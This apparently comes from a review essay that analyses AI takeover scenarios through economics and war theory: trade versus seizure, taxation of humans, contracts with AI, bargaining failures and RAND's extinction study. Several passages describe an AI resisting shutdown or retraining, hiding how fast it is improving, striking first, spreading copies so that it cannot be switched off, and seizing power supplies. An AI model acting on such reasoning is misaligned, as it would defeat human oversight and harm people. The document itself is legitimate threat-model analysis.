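Greenblatt's 20% in step 2 covers three kinds of failure, one of which is impatience. A patient AI loses almost nothing by waiting a month, but an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 a year loses about 0.08% of everything it values. That is hundreds of thousands of times more than the billionth it might be willing to give up to spare people. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would usually have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from people.

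Competition between AIs could be worse for people. If several AIs are racing to expand and their industry doubles every month, one that pauses for a month to protect people ends up half the size of a rival that doesn't. Even if every AI preferred people to live, people could still die unless the AIs reached an agreement. Christiano considers fighting between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster can win one side a much larger share of resources even when the AIs as a group gain nothing.

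The AI might also care slightly about sparing people but never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that take little effort. For example, you might be willing to pay a penny to save a beetle but never arrange to do it. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence running a huge industrial project might be better than we are at acting on small priorities, and considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

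Even if slight concern is enough to make the AI spare people, it might not leave the Earth habitable. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then boil the oceans. Greenblatt guesses that the pause would take less than a month. Keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI by up to three years, though probably by less than one. Either delay would matter little to a patient AI, but one that cared only enough to accept the shorter delay would choose the shelters. Running scanned minds on computers might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has.

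People in a shelter on a ruined planet would have avoided extinction, but they would depend on the AI for air and food, which would leave them disempowered and perhaps subjugated. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that a superintelligence with a secure lead could easily spare enough for people to flourish, but that they would have only what it allotted them and would have lost the rest of the future.

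### Buyers nobody has met

Greenblatt thinks the motive in step 1 might come from somebody else giving the AI an incentive to spare people, rather than from kindness. He has guessed that about 60% of his hope comes from this possibility and 40% from AIs that care about people without such an incentive.

In the simplest version, a paperclip maximiser spreading through space might one day meet an alien civilisation that likes to see other species survive and would trade paperclips for living humans. If keeping humans alive takes almost no resources, the AI might do so in case such a trade becomes possible.

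In another version, called acausal trade, two agents who can never communicate each work out what the other would want. Each then does the other a favour because it expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose people in another branch of history built an AI that shares their values. They might make some paperclips for paperclip maximisers elsewhere that spare their humans. A maximiser would then have a reason to spare us, if it cared about paperclips it would never see.

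A third version uses simulations. Somebody could create AIs that wrongly believe they have just conquered their world, and reward those that treat people well. Our AI might be unable to rule out that it was one of them. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of a reward equal to 1% of its resources, the expected gain would be 10⁻⁸ of those resources, ten times the billionth needed to spare people.

Soares said that one theory of such cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Other critics accept that the AI might trade, but doubt that the buyers would want what we want. Some buyers might offer more for a frozen specimen than for a free society. Most would also still be interested in a stored brain scan, so the AI could kill everyone and still have something to sell. And if humanity lost here because alignment is very hard, it probably lost in most other branches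 too, which would leave few survivors to trade for our lives.

Greenblatt replies that only a tiny fraction of agents need to care, and that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for us as death. But a bidder with a collector's interest in us could want us as frozen specimens without being cruel. It is hard to think of any evidence that could settle this before a takeover, so it seems unwise to let more than half of one's hope depend on it.

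### What the disagreement is about

The two sides hardly disagree about the cost. Yudkowsky supplied the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure himself, and Greenblatt accepts that indifference would be fatal. Some of their other disagreements are about facts, such as whether one AI would win quickly or several would race. On this question, Soares's view is, oddly, the more hopeful one for people. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead, so he doubts that there would be long fights over resources, and an AI with no rivals could most easily wait a month.

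People disagree mainly about what a trained AI would value: whether it would care about people at all, whether it would set aside a share of its wealth for them or spare them only if it gave up little by doing so, and whether it would help them in ways they would accept. A better estimate of how much sparing people would delay it wouldn't resolve this. Researchers could test part of this by offering AI systems larger and larger gains for sacrificing a weaker party and seeing whether they still spare it, though a system might recognise the test.

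Soares and Shulman also disagree about what people should value. Soares said he hadn't thought much about whether humanity might survive on some spare asteroid, because that mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Shulman answered that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

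## Trade, taxation or seizure

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them their land if it gained more by trading with them than by robbing them. J. Storrs Hall, one of the optimists Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to, expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically for this reason. He relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle is correct, but it shows only that trading can be better than not trading, and a superintelligence could also take what it wanted.

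### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky, who thinks people put far too much weight on the principle, explains it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hotdogs and buns:

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, both get what they wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

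The swap works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog leaves both better off.

Only these ratios matter, so the gains don't disappear when one side becomes far more capable. If Freedonia became 1,000 times faster at making both goods, Sylvania would still save its five hours, but Freedonia would save only 3.6 seconds, and checking the hotdogs might take longer than that. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, which you might refuse even if the toddler worked for nothing.

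### Horses

Work can also pay too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage ensures there is always something people should do if everyone wants to maximise total output, but that this isn't enough for people to flourish. Suppose robots are plentiful and each does a person's daily work for $2, while the person needs $5 a day for food and shelter. Nobody would pay the person more than $2 a day, so anyone who lived on wages alone would starve.

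Something like this happened to horses. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account of how engines, particularly tractors, reduced the need for draft horses. Owners sold many for slaughter, and several breeds declined significantly. According to a reader of the LessWrong essay, who gives no source, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and around 6.65 million more recently.

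However, horses never traded with anyone. They couldn't refuse to work, and they owned neither themselves nor their pasture. The LessWrong essay argues that this is why the theory doesn't apply to them. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and either country could refuse to trade and make both goods itself. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal instead, he would still want an efficient division of labour, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted for them.

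Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that the horses are among the most common objections to his view that AI won't make human labour worthless. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* gives three reasons why people might do better:

- Engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI systems aren't perfect substitutes for people.
- People can use new technology and machines to become more productive, and horses can't.
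- People own the AI systems, and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make.

These are good reasons to expect that people will still have work alongside AI they control, though wages could still fall across the economy. The reasons are weaker for a superintelligence with capable robots, because it would be a much closer substitute for people than today's AI is. People would also no longer own the superintelligence if it had taken over.

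### Land worth more than labour

For a long time Europeans in North America traded with Native Americans for furs, and both sides gained. But settlers who wanted to farm had more use for the land than for the people living on it. By the early 1830s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a ruling in their favour from the US Supreme Court. Georgia still gave away their land in a lottery, and in 1838 the US Army forced most of those who remained to leave.

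Yudkowsky uses the dispossession of Native Americans to show that Ricardo's principle didn't guarantee their labour would be worth more to Europeans than their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Europe could have grown richer by trading peacefully, but might have grown richer still by taking the land. Sometimes a conqueror takes both the land and the labour. The essay also warns that relative strength changes, so a group that respects another's property today may stop when it no longer has to.

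A rough calculation shows how an AI might compare the value of people's work with the value of the land that feeds them. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops turn 1% of the sunlight that reaches them into food, which is a generous estimate, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that turn a fifth of that sunlight into electricity would produce 2,000 watts on the same land. At four cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $2 a day, much less than most people's work is worth today. That could change if machines could do more than a person's work with 2,000 watts.

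### Stealing zinc

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI's choice between trade and theft. Thompson grants much of the pessimists' case by assuming that the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc, which people own. Thompson then weakens people's position in stages across four settings.

At first people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. It would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be caught and punished. It therefore buys zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so only if punishing it leaves them better off than accepting the loss. They might not cut the power to a data centre over a lorryload of zinc if hospitals relied on the same data centre. Thompson accepts that it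 may be best to tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

In the second setting the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals, each in control of its own territory. If the local AI seizes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less, and never come back. A patient AI may therefore take only some of the zinc each year and leave enough for people to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It fails if the AIs collude or if people can't move. It protects people only if the AI wants something they can take with them, such as their skills. They can't take their farmland or its sunlight, so an AI that wanted the land might prefer that they leave.

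In the third setting, the AI is the only ruler and people cannot leave. It can now take everything at once, or tax people and leave them enough to keep producing. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from its prosperity because there is more to tax.

### When taxing beats seizing

Three quantities describe the ruler's choice:

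- S is what it gets in the first period if it seizes everything.
- T is what it gets in each period if it taxes instead.
- s is what it gets in each later period after seizing everything.

Thompson assumes that S > T > s. People who have lost everything have little reason to make more zinc, so there is less to take later.

Let δ be the AI's discount factor, which is near 1 if it is patient. The total value of taxing for ever is

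T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and the total value of seizing is

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs. Rearranged, this becomes

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or two thirds. Seizing everything would bring in 60 more immediately but 30 less in every later period, so the AI would do it only if it were impatient. The same condition applies to skimming in the second setting, where s is what the AI gets after people have fled.

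Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. Some safety researchers want to build short-sighted AI systems, since such systems would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would take everything at once.

All of this assumes that T is greater than s. That is reasonable if people do the mining, but machines might be able to work the land after the people are gone. In that case s would be the machines' output, and could be much larger. Suppose S stays at 100 and T at 40, but s rises to 50, so that cleared land is worth more to the machines than taxed people. The required discount factor is then 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot be above 1.

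| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing if s = 10 | Value of seizing if s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,050 |

The last column drops one of the paper's assumptions, so it isn't Thompson's result. It shows that an AI's patience protects people only while they are worth more to it than what would replace them. Once they aren't, a more patient AI has even more to gain from replacing them.

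Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. A superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to people. That is a good reason for it not to do the work itself, but it could also build simple mining robots that needed little of its attention, and then choose between the robots and people.

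T and s could also change over time. An AI that had just taken over might have few robots and depend heavily on human workers, so s would be small. If s rose as the AI built more robots, a patient AI could tax people for twenty years and then clear them off the land, much as farmers kept their horses until they had tractors. The model can't show this because it holds T and s constant.

### Payment in advance

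Thompson's fourth setting seems the worst, because the AI gets only one chance to take anything and has no stake in people's future. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc. The model draws on work by the economist Peter Leeson on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People move first and protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. The AI can steal what little there is, ignore them, or pay them in advance to make more.

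In this setting, the AI prefers trading with people to ignoring them, and prefers ignoring them to stealing, which would gain it almost nothing. But if it pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc. Let E be the value of the zinc it buys, I the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait. The AI pays if β is at least I/E. For example, if E is 60 and I is 45, β must be at least 0.75. If β is below I/E, the AI leaves people alone, and they are poor but survive.

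Thompson argues that the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. This reasoning works for anything that takes human effort to make, but not for land, sunlight or ore in the ground, which exist whether or not people work. If the AI sought those resources, people would gain no leverage over it by refusing to work.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. The test with s = 50 suggests that a far-sighted AI could be just as dangerous if people's work were worth less to it than their land.

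### The rational autocrat

Even the model's favourable result leaves people badly off. In the third setting the AI never trades, because taxing always brings in more. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat", and people under it have no choices left. This is subjugation, and if permanent it could also be an existential catastrophe. Thompson's claim that people would avoid catastrophe is true only in the narrower sense that the AI wouldn't take everything.

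Thompson applies the same logic to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them, and would avoid torture that reduced their output. Thompson sees this as a protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it would protect people only while treating them well was profitable, and an AI that gained more by using fear than by providing healthcare would have a reason to use fear.

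The model also treats humanity as a single producer, so it doesn't show how many people the AI would keep. People too old or ill to work pay no tax but still need food. Workers might produce less if the AI let their children or parents die, which would give it some reason to look after these dependants. Otherwise it would keep only people who produced at least as much as they consumed. The number of American horses fell from 20 million to 4.5 million, which shows that a species can survive such a policy with a much smaller population.

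Subjugation may therefore be the rational strategy for an AI that needs human workers and has no rivals to fear. As long as the AI needs those workers, subjugation is also easier to explain than extinction, but it becomes less stable as machines improve. An AI that cared slightly about people might keep them even after it stopped needing their work, but Thompson's model deliberately excludes that possibility.

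### A machine that can't trust its own agents

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives a different reason why a paperclip maximiser might never seize anything. The paper starts with what economists call a jungle economy, in which anyone with more power can take everything from anyone with less. In such an economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources ends up with everything. But a newly built AI doesn't have that power and must first acquire it.

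Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip maximiser then has the same problem with this specialist that people had with the maximiser. The specialist would be stronger than the maximiser and would want resources for its own purposes, so it would take them all and leave none for making paperclips. The maximiser foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, which can find better ways of making paperclips but can't overpower it, and it has to buy anything else it needs.

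The maximiser could tell the specialist to hand over whatever it seized and then shut down. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. It would always see some chance of needing more power later, so it would keep the resources to get it.

The argument works only if the specialist is almost certain to betray the maximiser. Suppose the maximiser could make a million paperclips by trading, or a trillion if a loyal specialist seized the Earth for it. Taking the risk would produce more paperclips on average if the specialist had more than a one-in-a-million chance of staying loyal. A superintelligence might well be able to build a specialist that reliable.

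Gans also says the argument fails if a single AI can become more powerful without changing its goals, because it then doesn't need a specialist and the original danger returns. Gans leaves open whether this is possible. An AI might also use exact copies of itself instead of a specialist, since it might trust them more than a specialist with different goals. Thompson doesn't rely on Gans's argument and assumes an AI strong enough to control its agents.

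### Contracts with machines

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law so that AI systems gain more from trade than from conflict. At present an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

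| | People ignore the AI | People attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores people | 3,000 points each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks people | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 points each |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 5,000 points instead of 3,000 if they leave it alone, and 1,000 instead of none if they attack. The same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 points each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

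Salib and Goldstein don't think a peace treaty between humans and AI systems would help. If one side broke it by destroying the other, the victims couldn't sue, and there might be no court left to hear the case. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either, because people would have a reason to withdraw it whenever that suited them. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and the deal would be small enough for a court to enforce.

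In their model each such deal is worth 3 points to both sides, and the deals can continue as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.999 per deal, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000 points, so attacking remains better however many deals follow. For trade to match attacking, the discount factor has to be at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, that is equivalent to a discount factor of only about 0.8 a year, but with one deal a year it would require extraordinary patience. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this calculation doesn't show whether a real AI would be patient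 enough.

For the deals to continue, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. If chips are scarce, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can save its chips for harder work, since people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is scarce, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

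They hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, after which it would again be short of chips rather than energy. That might work for a while, but an industry that kept doubling would eventually need more energy, and reactors on Earth would produce the waste heat that Balbi and Lingam calculated.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side could hurt the other and needed its business. A footnote in the same article describes a less equal case, in which the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising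 Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, but the damage to the economy didn't stop the inquisitors, who used the money to find more victims. A superintelligence might calculate better than they did, but if several AIs shared one human population, each could have the same incentive to take what it could and leave the losses to the others.

Salib and Goldstein aim their proposal at "moderately powerful" AI systems, which could do great harm but might lose a war. They concede that rights would make no difference if an AI could defeat people at almost no risk and had no use for their work. They also recognise that an AI might use its earnings to reach that level, so they would deny it the right to improve or copy itself and would punish violations severely, which is easier once it has property to lose. They add that without rights, conflict would have come sooner anyway.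 That follows from the payoffs in their first game, and they acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If people could have kept control of the AI without granting it rights, granting them might make people less safe.

Even with rights in place, either side might attack because it feared the other was about to. The rights also work only while somebody can enforce them. Human courts could fine a moderately powerful AI or take away its property, but they couldn't do that to a superintelligence. It would keep its contracts only as long as doing so served its goals better than taking the land.

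## How a contest could become a war, and whether humanity could lose it

Taking land by force usually means fighting the people who live there, and fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) called it the central puzzle about war that wars happen despite these losses. Two rational opponents could agree to a split that reflected each side's chance of winning, and share what the war would have destroyed. To explain a war between them, you have to show why they didn't reach such an agreement.

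### A bargain for every war

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each side $20 and give each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same calculation works for unequal opponents. Suppose people and an AI dispute a power supply worth 100. The AI won't accept less than it expects to get from a war, so the most people can bargain for is 100 times their chance of winning, plus whatever a war would cost the AI:

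| AI's chance of winning | What a war would cost the AI | The most people could bargain for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 20 | 30 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every row contains a bargain, but people might not survive the one in the last row. Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and nobody could feed eight billion people on 0.2% of it.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. Goldstein leaves out much stronger systems because they would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The paper therefore covers the period before superintelligence, when people would still have something to bargain with. Goldstein thinks war would be a serious risk even then, because bargaining can fail in several ways.

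### Hidden strength

A contest can become a war if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory in Fearon's example, each expects $80 from a war after costs, and no split of $100 can give them both that much. Milder overconfidence may still leave room for a deal. The two sides can settle if each puts its own chance of winning at 65%, because each then expects $45 from a war, but not if each puts it at 75% and expects $55.

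Rational opponents who disagree about who would win could in principle compare what they know and correct the mistake. Fearon uses the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 to show why they might not. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

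Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be especially common between people and AI. Developers measure AI systems with standard tests, but there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war. There has also been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and so put their chance of winning at 100%. An AI trying to correct them would have the same problem as Japan, because showing what it could do would also show people what to defend against.

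Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, which would reduce the risk of war by mistake. But Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that some wars start because one side has learned more about the other. During 1939, Britain became more confident that Hitler wanted more than Britain would concede, which made it more willing to fight. In the same way, accurate tests might show people that an AI they could still defeat would soon be too strong for them.

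### Promises that a growing power can't keep

Suppose people and an AI share a power supply worth 100 a year for three years. A war would cost each side 20, and the winner would take that year's supply and all later ones. People would probably win a war now, but the AI is improving quickly:

| Year | People's chance of winning | What the AI expects from a war that year | The most it would leave people from then on |
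|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 290 |
| 2 | 50% | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 10% | 70 | 30 |

If people attack in the first year, they expect to get 0.9 × 300 − 20, or 250. If they don't, the AI can let them have the first year's entire supply of 100. But from the second year it will insist on at least 80 of the remaining 200, which leaves people at most 120. Peace is worth at most 220 to them, so they attack.

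Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave people 260 and the AI 40 over the three years. The AI expects only 10 from a war in the first year, so it would promise to accept 40. But people know that by the second year it could get 80 by fighting and would have no reason to keep its promise.

The size and speed of the change matter. If people's chance of winning fell from 90% to 80% and then to 70%, peace could be worth up to 280 to them and they would not need to attack. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately, and can do so even when both sides know everything about each other.

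Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts with AI. Systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting it improve itself would weaken people in the same way. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

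This seems the most worrying of Goldstein's arguments, because the bargain fails without anybody making a mistake. The example assumes that people would recognise the danger in the first year and act together, which they might not. But they might lose much less than 20 by moving first, since "attacking" an AI could simply mean switching it off. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving, or to strike before people did.

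### Striking first

Fearon illustrates the fear of a first strike with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Regular trade, as Salib and Goldstein propose, could help, but only by giving each side more to gain from keeping the other alive.

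Suppose that whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the disputed 100, and that each side still loses 20 in a war. Each expects 60 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 60 to stay peaceful. Together they need 120, which is more than the 100 available. If the first attacker's chance were only 65%, each would need 45, and they could share the 100 peacefully.

Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem between people and AI. They think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent, so people might want to act early. The AI could foresee this, and both sides might then have a reason to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have mostly worried about an AI that harms people while carrying out its task, and have neglected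 the possibility that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war on its own. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer bargains that both sides would keep. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking early, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. With AI, the weapons wouldn't stay the same for long, so those years of peace are less reassuring. An AI with copies on computers around the world would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to launch one, but once it had spread that far, people would have lost their best chance of stopping it.

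### Where a war would stop

Even a war that has started can remain limited. Goldstein models this as a choice that each side makes without knowing what the other will do:

| | People hold back | People fight without limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds back | 0.4 each | AI 0, people 0.3 |
| AI fights without limits | AI 0.3, people 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But with these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

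The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents form such expectations around obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear weapons and all others. A limit works best when it protects both sides, as sparing civilians does. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests, among other things, giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over and stop at.

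Schelling's theory needs both sides to recognise the same limits, and an AI trained on human writing would at least know which ones people consider obvious. It is harder to see what people could threaten if the AI ignored those limits. Difficulty enforcing limits would make a war worse, but it doesn't give either side much reason to start one.

### The case for a settlement

Most conflicts between governments don't end in war. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* writes that this makes it reasonable to expect AI systems to compromise with people, since many social scientists think war is usually worse than a deal.

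Resources such as land and electricity are also easier to share than some of the things people have fought over, because they can be divided in any proportion. The Franco-Prussian War began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon notes that probably nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI could help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments. Similar methods might work between people and an AI. For example, the AI could give people the means to destroy something it valued if it broke an agreement, though this would have to keep working as the AI became more capable.

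If the two sides were about equally strong and their strength changed slowly, a settlement seems much more likely than a war. But a settlement reflects how strong each side is at the time. If the AI kept growing and could demand new terms every year, people's maximum share would fall from 70 to 30 to 6, as in the first table. They could end up about as badly off as if they had fought a war and lost.

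### Strength in numbers

AI systems might win a war without being cleverer than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have enough computers to run a great many copies, by one estimate several hundred million for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and equivalent to perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Governments would worry about a hostile foreign population of that size and skill even if it could reach them only through the internet.

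Switching the computers off would work while the copies were in a few known places and people could manage without them, but it would be much harder if the copies had spread or were running hospitals and power grids. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence might also persuade people to leave it on, though this would presumably be harder for a human-level system.

The argument depends more on whether the copies would act together. Goldstein borrows another example from Schelling, in which a mob of twenty could easily overpower a man with six bullets, but will fail if its members can't coordinate. He suggests building AI systems in many different ways so that they would find it hard to combine, and some might then fight on the human side. The need to coordinate weakens the argument from numbers, because several hundred million AI systems with different goals wouldn't fight as one side.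 But copies of a single system would probably find it easier to cooperate, and companies have an obvious reason to run many copies of whichever system works best.

### A decisive lead

A superintelligence might not need large numbers to win. Bostrom and others have argued that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. In the terms of the first table, its chance of winning would then be close to 100%, and it would lose almost nothing in a war.

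Most of the debate about such a lead concerns countries racing to build the technology. Some analysts fear that the winner could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks the rivals could develop countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Rendall and colleagues also report a comparison with gorillas, who couldn't have guessed how humans would defeat them.

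The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can think of how humanity would lose, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could win quickly. Even a superintelligence would need time to build things and run experiments, and its rivals could use that time. Spies would be less help against an AI than against a country. They could copy a rival country's AI system for their own country to run, but people who copied a hostile superintelligence would only have a second hostile superintelligence.

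### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

A side can lose a war without everyone on it dying. In 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied the harder question of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all of them sceptical. They hypothesised that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

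Researchers examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to cause human extinction, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population eventually.

They concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction by the other two routes, but thought it would be immensely difficult to bring about and couldn't happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

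1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people, because it would still have work to do after society had collapsed

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

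RAND's first item doesn't fit the argument about resources, in which people die because a superintelligence wants something else. The difference arises because RAND studied threats that an AI would have to plan carefully to use to kill everyone. An industry that kept doubling could make the planet uninhabitable with its waste heat without any such plan. RAND's finding that extinction couldn't happen by accident therefore applies to the three threats it examined, not to industrial expansion. The second and fourth items would still be necessary, because an AI running such an industry would have to control it and manage without human workers.

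### Survivors and an opponent that stays

RAND's main reason for optimism is strong. *Extinction of the Human Species* similarly argues that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to miss the threat or fail to respond to it in time. Populations that isolated themselves early would be especially hard to reach.

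Most disasters also end, but an AI that had won a war would still be there and could go after the survivors. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues in reply to the study that an AI would have no reason to hurry once people had lost control, because they would probably never regain it. A small but steady decline in the number of survivors would then be enough to cause extinction. If that number fell by 5% a year, 800,000 people would become fewer than 3,000 in about 110 years.

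This reply weakens the argument from numbers and dispersal, which mainly protect people against a single event. But it assumes that the AI would still want the survivors dead or want what they lived on. A few thousand people on a remote island couldn't build a rival superintelligence, and the island might not be worth taking. An AI that had attacked out of fear might lose interest in people once they were harmless. One that wanted every resource would reach the island eventually, and the survivors' lives would then depend on whether it cared about them at all.

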